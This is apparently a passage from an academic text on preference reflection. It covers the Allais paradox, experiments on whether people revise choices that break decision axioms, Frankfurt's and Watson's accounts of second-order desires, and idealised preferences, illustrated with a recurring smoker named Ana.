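Many people, including Savage at first, prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $2,500,000 a utility of 1 and $500,000 a utility of *x*. If someone who maximises expected utility prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then

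x > 0.10 + 0.89x, so 0.11x > 0.10.

If she also prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then 0.10 > 0.11x. No value of *x* satisfies both.

She has broken the independence axiom. Let R be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000 and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Gamble 1 is an 11% chance of $500,000 mixed with an 89% chance of $500,000, and Gamble 2 is an 11% chance of R mixed with the same 89% chance of $500,000. Gamble 3 is an 11% chance of $500,000 and Gamble 4 is an 11% chance of R, each mixed with an 89% chance of nothing. Independence requires that the 89% shared by each pair make no difference, so someone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

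Savage made this easier to see by imagining a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

The last column is again the same within each pair, so Savage considered only tickets 1–11. On those tickets, both pairs offer a choice between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. Savage found that he preferred the $500,000, so he stayed with Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he granted that in one sense a subjective preference cannot be wrong.

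He could see from the axiom that his choices were inconsistent, but not which one to change. Someone who prefers the chance of $2,500,000 could become consistent by choosing Gambles 2 and 4.

A defender of the original choices can object that reading the table one column at a time hides the certainty of Gamble 1. Someone who takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 wins nothing when she could have had a fortune for sure. If she takes Gamble 4 and wins nothing, she can tell herself that she would probably have won nothing anyway. If that difference matters, Savage overlooked a good reason for his first answer because he relied on the table.

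### Arguments on both sides

Savage already believed in the axiom, so his reversal is weak evidence about anyone else. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes an early test by Kenneth MacCrimmon, who in 1968 discussed such axioms with business executives for about half an hour. Most of the executives' choices fitted the axioms either from the start or after the discussion. But later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have steered them without meaning to.

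In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem. Those who had broken Savage's independence axiom then read Savage's argument for it, and the others read an argument for Allais's pattern. When everyone chose again, few people changed their answers, and breaking the axiom remained the most common response.

The sample was small and the money was imaginary, so researchers at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. At first, 60 people broke the axiom, and 32 of them switched to consistent choices after reading Savage's argument. But of the 87 who were consistent at first, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading the argument for it. The second time, 61 people broke the axiom, one more than before.

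The arguments did change which violations people committed. At first, about as many people broke the axiom in the opposite direction as followed Allais's pattern, choosing the riskier gamble in the first pair and the safer one in the second. There is no well-known argument for that combination, and most people who had chosen it gave it up. After the arguments, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern. An experimenter who presented only Savage's argument might have concluded that people regard their violations as mistakes.

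### Choosing rules and then breaking them

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people choose their own axioms without giving them arguments. They presented each axiom to 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, as a rule that could make choices for them. If a student accepted the transitivity rule and had chosen lottery A over B and B over C, the rule would pick A over C for her. If she declined it, she would make that choice herself. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, so she had to decide whether she wanted the rule in general, before she knew which choices it would apply to.

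Besides transitivity and independence, there were four other axioms:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: taking away an option that a person did not choose should not change her choice among the rest.
- Dominance: she should choose a lottery that gives her a better chance of a good prize, however high she sets the bar for "good".
- Branch independence: if two lotteries have a part in common, replacing that part in both should not change her choice. (Savage's table is an example, with tickets 12–100 as the common part.)
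- Consistency: she should choose the same way when she faces the same choice again.

People might accept any rule an experimenter offers, or accept rules to save the effort of choosing. To check, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who picks A over B and B over C would pick C over A. People accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites only about 10%.

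The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which earlier researchers had used to provoke violations of the axioms. Accepting an axiom did not make people more likely to follow it. They broke axioms they had accepted in 30% of cases and axioms they had declined in 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. Three-quarters of those who had accepted the independence axiom broke it at least once.

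Finally, a screen showed each person every conflict between her choices and the rules she had accepted. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Of the 468 conflicts with the axioms, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47%, dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict standing in 37%. In the other 3%, they did both or made changes that still broke the axiom. The last column below gives the equivalent of the first for people who accepted an opposite rule and then broke it.

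| | Changed choices to fit the axiom | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict | Changed choices to fit the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% |
| Branch independence | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% |
| Dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% |
| All | 47% | 13% | 37% | 20% |

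Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes by people's own standards. The conflicts that people left unresolved are harder to interpret. Someone might accept a rule in general but want an exception in this case, not understand how the rule applies, or simply be tired. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, they left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved but 65% of their last ones.

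The result for independence is much weaker than the overall figure. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this axiom again online with 500 people, and 75% accepted it while 25% accepted its opposite. When people broke the rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, and this rate was the same for the axiom and its opposite. Since people also corrected their choices to fit a rule that there is no good reason to follow, their corrections towards independence are poor evidence that they find the axiom compelling.

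Among the online participants, the less reflective were more likely to revise in favour of independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck measured reflection with a test whose questions had tempting wrong answers. Participants who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence 36% of the time and dropped it 17% of the time. For those who scored above average, the figures were 27% and 30%.

### Which axioms people correct towards

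Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data in *Reconsidering mistakes*. The original test had treated every conflict as a separate piece of evidence, so someone with ten conflicts counted ten times as much as someone with one. Axioms tested with more lotteries also counted for more. Bayle and colleagues instead calculated how often each person corrected her violations of each rule, then compared the axioms with their opposites. People still corrected more towards the axioms overall, but when the axioms were taken one at a time, only transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives showed a clear difference.

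That does not show that people reject the other four. For example, only 5% of participants had accepted the opposite of consistency, so there was almost nobody to compare with the many people who revised their choices to fit consistency.

Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 451 people that tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives. People who had accepted the axiom and then broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for those who had accepted and broken its opposite. This confirms the earlier result, but the effect is much smaller. The endorsements also look less reliable, since 78% accepted the axiom and 51% accepted its opposite. At least 29% therefore accepted both, even though the two rules always require conflicting choices.

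Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on independence. People may reject the axiom, as the experiments with written arguments suggest, or they may fail to see that they have broken it, because rules about mixtures of lotteries are complicated. An adviser would need to know which explanation is right, because someone who has not understood a rule might still want help following it.

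### Violations people stand by

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original experiment had made the axioms look too attractive by showing them next to absurd opposites and not suggesting why a person might want to break them. They offered 237 people in Bonn four axioms without the opposites, and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. Acceptance ranged from 40% for branch independence to 83% for dominance.

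Their lotteries also gave people a possible reason to break the axioms. In this example, the same random draw determines the prize in both lotteries.

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but A has a 62% chance of paying at least €9 and B only 58%. Dominance therefore requires choosing A. But if the draw falls in the last column, someone who chose A gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. A person might choose B to avoid the regret she would feel in that case.

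Everyone then reviewed all the choices relevant to each axiom, including people who had declined the axiom or never broken it. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up accepting the axiom, and intentional if the person kept breaking the axiom and ended up declining it. About 70% of the violations that met either definition were intentional. For dominance, mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common.

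Some of these "intentional" violations may not be intentional. In about 70% of all the violations labeled this way, the person had declined the choice assistant at the start and never changed her mind about it. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule, and expects to follow it anyway, has no strong reason to let it choose for her. She might then break it without noticing and leave her answers unchanged at the end because she is tired. Herweg and colleagues would count her as rejecting the axiom.

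Excluding everyone who declined an axiom at the start creates the opposite problem, because these are the people most likely to reject it. When Herweg and colleagues excluded them from their own data, the intentional share fell from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 91% to 63% for branch independence. Much of the disagreement between the two experiments therefore comes from which participants they count.

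### Reconsidering retirement investments

Benjamin and colleagues showed people only their own answers, without stating any axiom. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and presented the same investments in several formats. One format showed an investment as two 50% chances in a row, while another combined them into a single draw. If a student chose differently in the two formats, a screen showed her both choices and asked whether they should be the same. If she said yes, she could change either choice, both or neither.

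Many of the screens showed pairs of choices that already agreed. The 237 students who came back for a second session changed these pairs only 1.9% of the time, but made conflicting pairs consistent 46% of the time. An invitation to reconsider was therefore not enough by itself to make people change their answers. But a student who learns that her answers conflict may take this as a hint that she has done something wrong, which she wouldn't get if her answers agreed.

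At the start of the first session, these students' choices conflicted in 22% of the cases where a conflict was possible. By the end of the second session, the rate had fallen to 8%. It did not fall for one axiom, under which alternatives that are no longer open should not affect a later choice. Students violated that axiom about 14% of the time both before and after reconsidering. Some of them may think that what might have happened is relevant, as defenders of Allais's pattern do.

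### A change of mind or noise

People also give different answers to the same question when nobody has asked them to reconsider. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as their years on the waiting list, how much they used to drink and how many children depended on them. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, in a new order each time so that people would not recognise them. On average, people changed their answers to these comparisons between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

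Asking the same question twice in one session helps to separate noise from a change of mind. Suppose someone has a settled view but gives the wrong answer by accident with probability *e*. Two of her answers will disagree with probability

d = 2e(1 − e).

If *e* is 10%, *d* is 18%. Now suppose that there is also a probability *c* that she changes her mind between two sessions. Answers from different sessions will then disagree with probability

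d + c(1 − 2d).

If her answers disagree 18% of the time within a session and 24% of the time between sessions, *c* is 0.06/0.64, or about 9%. This assumes the accidents are independent. If she remembers her answer from ten minutes ago and repeats it, the calculation will underestimate the noise and overestimate how often she changes her mind.

Even a real change may not be an improvement. Keswani and colleagues found that some people relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They might have worked out what mattered most to them, or become bored and looked for a shortcut. Their choices would be the same either way. The researchers, who wanted to know which answers an AI system should learn from, concluded that the system would also need people's reasons.

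Random errors could also produce apparent corrections. Suppose someone prefers the safer investment in both formats but answers wrongly 10% of the time, so her two answers conflict 18% of the time. If she answered both questions again, 82% of those conflicts would disappear without any reflection. But 18% of the pairs that had agreed would now conflict, and Benjamin and colleagues found that students changed only 1.9% of such pairs. The students were evidently not just answering again at random, though many may have been correcting accidental errors in their first answers.

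### Discovery, creation and deference

A person who revises a choice may be discovering what she preferred all along, forming a new preference, or doing what she thinks the experimenter wants. When Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had revised their choices, 46% said they had made a mistake at first, which fits discovery. Another 38% said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted, which sounds more like forming a new preference. Only about 1% said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, but people who defer to an experimenter may not admit it or even realize it.

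The three explanations make different predictions about what happens when people read different arguments, and about what they choose later.

| | After reading opposing arguments | Weeks later, without a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | people with similar preferences end up with similar choices | the revised choices last |
| Creation | the choices depend on which argument people read | the revised choices last |
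| Deference | the choices depend on which argument people read | people return to their old choices |

In the Osnabrück experiment, each argument led some people to switch, which seems to count against discovery. But people's first choices determined which argument they read, so the two groups may have differed from the start. In a related experiment, people who read both arguments switched about as often as people who read only the argument against their own choice. This makes deference to the experimenter a less likely explanation, because someone who reads both sides cannot tell which answer the experimenter prefers.

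The second session of the retirement study gives mixed evidence about whether revisions last. After two to four weeks, some of the inconsistency that students had removed from their choices had returned. But their final choices in the two sessions matched 72% of the time, compared with 68% for their initial choices, which suggests that their rankings had become slightly more stable. If students had only been tidying up their answers to please the experimenters, they might have settled on different choices each time. The result is consistent with students either discovering their preferences or creating them.

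A better experiment would take people whose choices conflict and assign them at random to different treatments. Some would answer again without hearing about the conflict, which would measure noise. Others would see the conflict with no argument, with Savage's argument, with Allais's argument, or with both. A different experimenter would ask everyone again a month later, using new sums of money. If the groups still differed after a month, reflection would probably have created some of their preferences. If only the groups that had read a single argument changed, and they soon changed back, deference would be a more likely explanation.

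If all the groups that saw the conflict settled on similar choices, the experiment could not show whether they had uncovered an existing preference or whether every kind of reflection had created the same one. An adviser might not need to know, because a considered preference is one that is coherent and stays stable under experience and reflection, even if it did not exist before the person thought about the question. But those who look for purified preferences beneath people's mistakes need a ranking that already existed.

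None of these experiments would give Ana a reason to reconsider smoking, because her choices are already consistent. She objects to one of the desires behind them, whereas Savage never asked whether he ought to want the money.

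## Desires about one's own desires

Only human beings seem able to object to their own desires. Other animals want things and choose between them, and some may deliberate. But the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that a person also cares which of her desires leads her to act.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something. Ana's craving is a first-order desire, while her wish to be rid of it is second-order. Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that actually leads her to act. If she wants a particular desire to be her will, she has a second-order volition.

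A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to crave the drug so he can understand his patients. He does not want to take it, and he may lock it away before he tries to develop the craving. Ana, by contrast, has a second-order volition, because she wants her desire for healthy lungs to determine what she does on the balcony.

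Frankfurt then imagines three addicts who have the same physical condition and always end up taking the drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and tries everything he can think of to resist it. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would take steps to renew it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which of his desires wins. He may plan cleverly to get the drug and may also have some desire to avoid it, but he never considers whether he wants the desire he acts on.

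On Frankfurt's view, the unwilling addict can truthfully say that he takes the drug against his will. He has sided with his desire to stay off the drug, so the craving that defeats it is in a sense not his own. The wanton cannot say this because he has not taken a side. The willing addict could not have stopped, but he takes the drug freely because he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

An economist who saw only the three men's drug purchases would give them all the same preference ranking. He could learn more by offering them a cure, because the unwilling addict would pay for it and the willing addict would pay to avoid it. Second-order desires can therefore affect what people choose, even when they don't affect whether someone takes the drug.

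Ana has no second-order volition about coffee, so when she buys it she acts as a wanton in Frankfurt's sense. There is nothing obviously wrong with buying coffee without asking whether one ought to want it, although "wanton" sounds like a criticism. Frankfurt notes that a person may form a second-order volition capriciously and "give no serious consideration to what is at stake". If Ana decided on a whim that she would rather not want coffee, she would have a second-order desire about it, but her desire for coffee would still be unevaluated because she would not have examined it.

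### Preferences among preferences

In *Preferences among Preferences* (1974), the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey showed how to fit desires about one's own desires into a utility function. In his theory, people rank propositions, which are things that can be true or false. Someone can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one even though she has no control over the weather. "Ana prefers smoking to abstaining" is also a proposition, so Ana can rank it too.

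Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, describes the connective "Pref" that Jeffrey introduced for this purpose. It joins two sentences to make a longer one, which can then go inside another sentence of the same kind. Ana's attitudes are

smoke Pref abstain

(abstain Pref smoke) Pref (smoke Pref abstain).

She prefers smoking to abstaining, but she would prefer to prefer abstaining. She is ranking actions in the first case and preferences in the second, so she isn't contradicting herself.

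Suppose Ana is thinking about a typical evening, where "craving" a cigarette means that she would rather smoke than not. She might crave one and still abstain, for example because the shop has run out.

| Outcome | Value to Ana | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| craves and smokes | 4 | 0.80 |
| craves and abstains | 1 | 0.17 |
| does not crave and abstains | 10 | 0.02 |
| does not crave and smokes | 3 | 0.01 |

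Jeffrey scores a proposition by its conditional expectation, which is the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes in which it is true. The score for smoking is the sum of value times probability over the two outcomes in which Ana smokes, divided by their total probability, 0.81.

| Proposition | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana smokes | (0.80 × 4 + 0.01 × 3) / 0.81 | 4.0 |
| Ana abstains | (0.17 × 1 + 0.02 × 10) / 0.19 | 1.9 |
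| Ana does not crave | (0.02 × 10 + 0.01 × 3) / 0.03 | 7.7 |
| Ana craves | (0.80 × 4 + 0.17 × 1) / 0.97 | 3.5 |

Ana prefers smoking to abstaining, and she also prefers not craving cigarettes to craving them. One utility function and one set of probabilities produce both rankings, so she satisfies the axioms without giving up either preference. The axioms do not show which preference an adviser should follow.

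This model can explain why someone smokes tonight and books an appointment at a clinic for Monday. But Jeffrey's numbers represent only what Ana chooses and what she wishes she wanted, not what she judges best. Abstaining scores badly because she will almost certainly be craving a cigarette if she abstains, and with the craving she values smoking at 4 and abstaining at 1. Yet the Ana of the first section thinks she should not smoke even while she craves a cigarette.

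The numbers also do not show why Ana would rather not crave cigarettes. An aunt might have promised her money for losing the craving. Ana could then have this preference without disapproving of the craving, just as Frankfurt's doctor wants a craving without approving of the drug.

Ana also would not want to lose the craving if she cared only about whether she smoked. Suppose smoking is worth 4 to her and abstaining 1, with or without the craving. Craving still scores 3.5, but not craving now scores only (0.02 × 1 + 0.01 × 4) / 0.03 = 2. She would want to keep the craving because it leads her to do what she values more. She would want to lose it only if she saw something bad in the craving itself or in its other effects, such as sleepless nights.

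### Rankings of rankings

Ana's wish concerns one preference, but a person might compare entire preference rankings. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, wanted economists to include such comparisons in their theories. He complained that if they define preference by choice, anyone who chooses consistently appears to maximise her own utility, whether she is "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist".

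Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that he distinguishes three motives: self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Ana smoked in the rain to protect her flatmate's lungs. If she did this because her flatmate's coughing upsets her, she acted from sympathy, and going outside made her feel better. If smoking indoors would have made her feel no worse, but she thought it wrong to fill the flat with smoke, she acted from commitment. An economist can easily include sympathy in a ranking of what is good for Ana. Commitment is harder to include because it can lead her to choose what is worse for her.

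Sen proposed adding a meta-ranking, a ranking of rankings. He applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best by their own ranking and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose Ana and her flatmate each decide whether to clean the kitchen. Each cell gives Ana's score and then her flatmate's.

| | Flatmate cleans | Flatmate does not clean |
|---|---|---|
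| Ana cleans | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ana does not clean | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever her flatmate does, Ana scores one point more by not cleaning, and the same is true for her flatmate. So neither cleans, and each scores 2. Suppose both instead act on a different ranking, which puts "we both clean" at the top. If each expects the other to clean, both will clean and score 3 by their actual rankings. Ana can therefore think it would be better for both of them to act on the cooperative ranking, even though it is not her own.

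An economist can use a meta-ranking, or ranking of rankings, to represent Ana's moral views without pretending that she enjoys cleaning. But she could have several meta-rankings. She might put a non-smoker's ranking at the top when she thinks about her health, and a sociable smoker's when she thinks about her friends. Unless one of these considerations matters more to her, she still has conflicting rankings and no way to choose between them.

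### Valuing and endorsing

The philosopher David Lewis gave second-order desires a more important role by using them to define what it is to value something. His paper, which first appeared in 1989, is reprinted as *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999). In a passage that Ferreira quotes in *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences?*, he describes a thoughtful addict who desires a high but does not desire to desire it. The addict has no desire for an ordinary, sober state of mind, but he wishes that he did. Lewis concludes that the addict values sobriety, because to value something is to desire to desire it. (What is really valuable is a further question for Lewis, and depends on what people would value under ideal conditions.)

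The definition explains valuing in terms of desire alone. By this standard, Ana values an evening without nicotine. But the doctor who wants to crave a drug does not value it, so Lewis's definition needs to exclude him, perhaps by counting only desires that a person wants to have for their own sake. The definition may also be too narrow. A father who has always loved his daughter may never have formed a desire to love her, but it would be odd to say that he does not value her. A defender could reply that he has the second-order desire without having noticed it, since the thought of losing his love for her would horrify him.

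Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) relies on reflection instead of a second layer of desire. When a person notices that she wants something, she can step back and ask whether the desire gives her a reason to act. For Korsgaard, it does only if she can still endorse acting on it after reflecting. However strong the desire is, she has to consider whether acting on it fits her conception of herself, for example as a parent, a friend or simply a human being.

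Ana's craving probably fails this test, however strong it is. Her desires to stay close to her brother and to have a quiet evening at home both pass, and the test does not show which she should prefer when they conflict. It can rule out some desires, but a utility function must also rank the ones that are left.

It is also unclear whether Ana's desire for coffee should count, since she has never reflected on it. If a desire counts only after she has reflected on it, she has no reason to buy coffee, which is hard to believe. If it counts as long as it *would* survive reflection, unevaluated desires can count too. But someone has to work out what she would say on reflection, and her answer might depend on when and how she reflected.

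### Whether second-order desires have authority

Frankfurt, Jeffrey and Lewis all describe second-order attitudes as desires or preferences. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why such desires should have special authority. If two of a person's desires conflict, a further desire that supports one of them only adds another desire to the conflict. Suppose Ana wants to lose her craving to smoke for the sake of her health, but also wants to keep it because she thinks smokers in old films look glamorous. Both are second-order desires, so their order cannot settle which of them has authority. She might also not care which one prevails, which would make her a wanton about her second-order desires.

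She could appeal to a third-order desire, such as a wish that she did not care about looking glamorous. But the same question arises about that desire, and then about a fourth-order one. Frankfurt saw this problem and wrote that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" stop someone from refusing to side with any desire until she has formed a higher-order desire about it.

Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by making a decisive commitment. Suppose a man wants, without reservation, to be guided by his desire to concentrate on his work. If someone asks whether he wants to want this, he can properly reply that the question does not arise. Watson calls this arbitrary, because Frankfurt has not explained what gives the commitment authority, other than that the man has stopped asking. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of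 a Person*, also finds the solution makeshift. If the man's commitment is open to criticism, the regress continues, and if it isn't, Frankfurt needs to explain why it should bind the man.

Frankfurt gave a better answer in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987). He compares the man to someone who adds up a column of figures and checks the answer. She could then check the check, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. A person who is wholehearted about a desire can likewise stop reflecting, because she has no conflict left to resolve and expects none to appear.

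This makes stopping less arbitrary, but desires differ from sums in an important way. A sum has a correct answer, and checking makes it more likely that the result is right. If Ana asks herself ten times whether she wants to lose her craving and says yes each time, she has learned that her view is stable, but not that it is right. A fanatic would pass the same test. Frankfurt could accept this, since he was trying to explain what makes a desire a person's own, not what makes it good.

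Wholeheartedness is also little help to people with mixed feelings. Frankfurt says that someone with an unresolved conflict among her second-order desires is in danger of having no preference about which first-order desire should move her to act. If Ana were torn between her health and the glamour, an adviser would have no settled preference to follow. People in that position may need advice more than people who have already decided.

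### Judging actions instead of desires

Watson instead thinks that when people deliberate, they usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires to act on. Ana asks herself whether to smoke, concludes that she should not, and therefore wants not to act on her craving. Her second-order desire has authority only because it comes from this judgement.

Watson distinguishes what people value from what they merely desire. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racket, even though he sees no value in doing so, not even a small value that the costs outweigh. On the Humean view, reason only calculates which action has the highest expected value. Watson, following Plato, holds that reason also assigns the values used in that calculation, and it assigns no positive value to the player's urge.

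This differs sharply from Thoma's approach, on which Ana's desire for nicotine counts along with her other desires. Watson admits that an unsatisfied desire can cause suffering. That suffering is a reason to get rid of the desire, and satisfying it is only one way to do so. If the point is to stop Ana's craving from bothering her, a nicotine patch might work as well as a cigarette. Someone who values a good meal, by contrast, would not be content with a pill that took away her hunger.

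As the meal shows, Watson is not hostile to appetites. People value some activities only because they have appetites for them, and may think they would lose something worthwhile if those appetites disappeared. Ana's appetite for coffee arises without any judgement, but she could easily judge that her life is better with it.

Ana judges gum better than a cigarette but wishes she wanted neither. Watson can explain this wish as a separate judgement about what kind of life is worth living. He identifies a person's values with the principles and aims that she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as part of a good and defensible life. He admits it is "something of a fiction" that most people have a clear conception of such a life.

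His account also suggests another way to stop the regress. Ana can question any one of her values, but only by relying on others. If she tried to reject them all at once, she would have no standpoint for judging them. She therefore doesn't need an endless series of higher desires, but the values she relies on may not be good.

### When the second-order desire is the problem

In the standard examples, the first-order desire is for a dangerous drug, so it is easy to side with the second-order desire. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, starts with a case in which Sandra desperately wants heroin but wishes she didn't. Many people think her desire for heroin is not part of her true self. Knobe then asks readers to consider the reverse. Suppose, for example, that Sandra wants to stay off heroin but wishes she still craved it, because all her old friends do. It seems odd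 to conclude that her true self is on the side of heroin. In the original case, people may have been responding to how bad heroin is for her rather than to the order of her desires.

Watson describes a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil. The man sees no reason to act on them, unlike a celibate who thinks that sex has some value but that another life would be more fulfilling. An adviser who followed the rule that second-order desires always take priority would help this man suppress his sexuality, but many people would think that his shame needed treatment instead.

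Requiring reflection does not necessarily help. The man may have thought about his desires for years and rejected them every time because of a religious identity that matters to him more than anything else. The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a similar problem for Korsgaard with the example of a mafioso who lives by a code of honour and might, on reflection, endorse a desire to hurt someone who has crossed him. Korsgaard replied that if he reflected further, he would see that valuing himself commits him to valuing other human beings. If she is right, the test can correct him, but the correction comes from the argument about humanity rather than from his endorsement of the desire.

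Watson's account only partly deals with attitudes people absorb from their upbringing. Someone may have learned as a child that divorce is always wicked, and may still feel guilty at the thought of it even though she sees no good reason to stay in her marriage. Watson would not count her aversion as one of her values, because it persists against her judgement. But if her upbringing had also shaped her judgement, she would sincerely defend staying married, and Watson would have to count that view as her own. To discount it, an adviser would need a reason to object to how she came to hold it.

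*Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) proposes giving second-order preferences a smaller role, in which they do not override first-order preferences and matter only to actions that change or maintain a person's preferences. On this view, Ana's wish to lose her craving is a reason to go to a clinic but has no direct bearing on whether she should have coffee or tea. This limit seems sensible, but it is hard to apply to smoking. Tonight's cigarette satisfies the craving and also helps to maintain it, so her second-order preference does bear on whether to smoke it. Under this limit, the man in Watson's example would still have a reason to try to get rid of his sexual desires.

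### Second-order preferences in welfare economics

Some economists want to use second-order preferences to judge which choices are mistakes. Ferreira calls a preference reflexive if the person identifies with it, meaning roughly that she approves of it or wants to act on it. The preference does not have to be stable or the result of careful reasoning. If someone breaks his diet by buying an ice cream on impulse and decides afterwards that he never really wanted to diet, Ferreira would not call the purchase a mistake.

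This approach affects how economists treat impatience. In a common model, a person gives full weight to what she enjoys today but multiplies the value of anything later by a number β less than 1. Suppose β is 0.5, and a man can choose between a treat worth 10 to him on Friday and one worth 15 on Saturday.

| When he chooses | Friday's treat | Saturday's treat | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | Saturday's |
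| Friday | 10 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | Friday's |

(The table leaves out the full model's steady discount for each day of delay.) The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin treat the extra weight on the present as an error and judge the man's welfare as if β were 1. By that standard, he should always wait until Saturday. Ferreira would ask the man what he thinks of his own impatience, and would count his choice on Friday as a mistake if he wishes he could wait, but not if he wants to live for the moment.

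Ferreira makes a similar point about changes of taste. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists should treat tastes as stable and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. But someone who likes meat may come to think eating it is wrong, wish she did not want it, and become a vegetarian. Her new choices conflict with her old ones, and an economist who did not ask about her values might wrongly try to explain the change by the price of beef.

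Ferreira suggests that second-order preferences could also help complete Bernheim and Rangel's ranking. Their rule left cake and apples unranked for Joe, who took whichever was at the front of the cafeteria. If Joe says that he identifies with choosing the apple but not the cake, an analyst could rank the apple higher. She would not have to claim that he had misunderstood his options or that a rational agent inside him preferred the apple.

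Silva-Leander (2024), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, responds to Sen's criticism by changing the axiom of revealed preference so that it describes how choices relate to underlying preferences when people do not consistently maximise utility. Silva-Leander uses the new versions of the axiom to construct two ranking rules for the capability approach, Sen's method of assessing how well off people are by what they are able to do and be.

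Asking people directly about their second-order preferences also has problems. Infante and colleagues' objection to purified preferences applies here too, since Joe might identify with his desire for the cake while he is eating it and with his desire for the apple when he looks in the mirror. People may also give the more respectable-sounding answer, since few want to tell an interviewer that they are happy to be greedy.

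For most purchases, people have no second-order preference. An economist who counted only choices that shoppers already identified with would have to ignore most of what they buy.

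## What a fully informed person would want

An idealised preference is what a person would prefer under specified better conditions, such as full information. For example, a shopper who wants coffee and has never considered whether she ought to might prefer something else if she knew more about coffee. Theorists use idealised preferences to correct desires that people have not evaluated, and sometimes to correct people's evaluations of their desires.

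Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives a simple case for counting what a person would want if fully informed. A man longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The pie would satisfy his desire but make him ill, and he would probably not want it if he knew about the allergy. The idea goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that anyone who defines a person's good by desire should use what the person would desire with a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. Sidgwick ultimately did not accept this definition, but many later philosophers accepted something close to it.

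### Four ways to improve the chooser

The economist John Harsanyi held that only a person's own preferences determine what is good for him, but he also thought it absurd to give unreasonable wants the same weight as reasonable ones. He therefore distinguished manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the best state of mind for choosing. If Ron has pneumonia and asks for the wrong medicine, his true preference is for the right one.

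In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi applies a similar test to drug addiction. An addict has strong reasons to stop, such as his health and family, and strong reasons to continue, such as his enjoyment of the drug and dread of withdrawal. Harsanyi thinks only the addict's own careful judgement can decide between them. If the addict considers the facts, decides to stop and shows that he is serious, for example by seeking medical help, his informed preference is to stop, even if he keeps giving in. If he decides to continue, his informed preference is to continue. By this test, Ana's informed preference is not to smoke.

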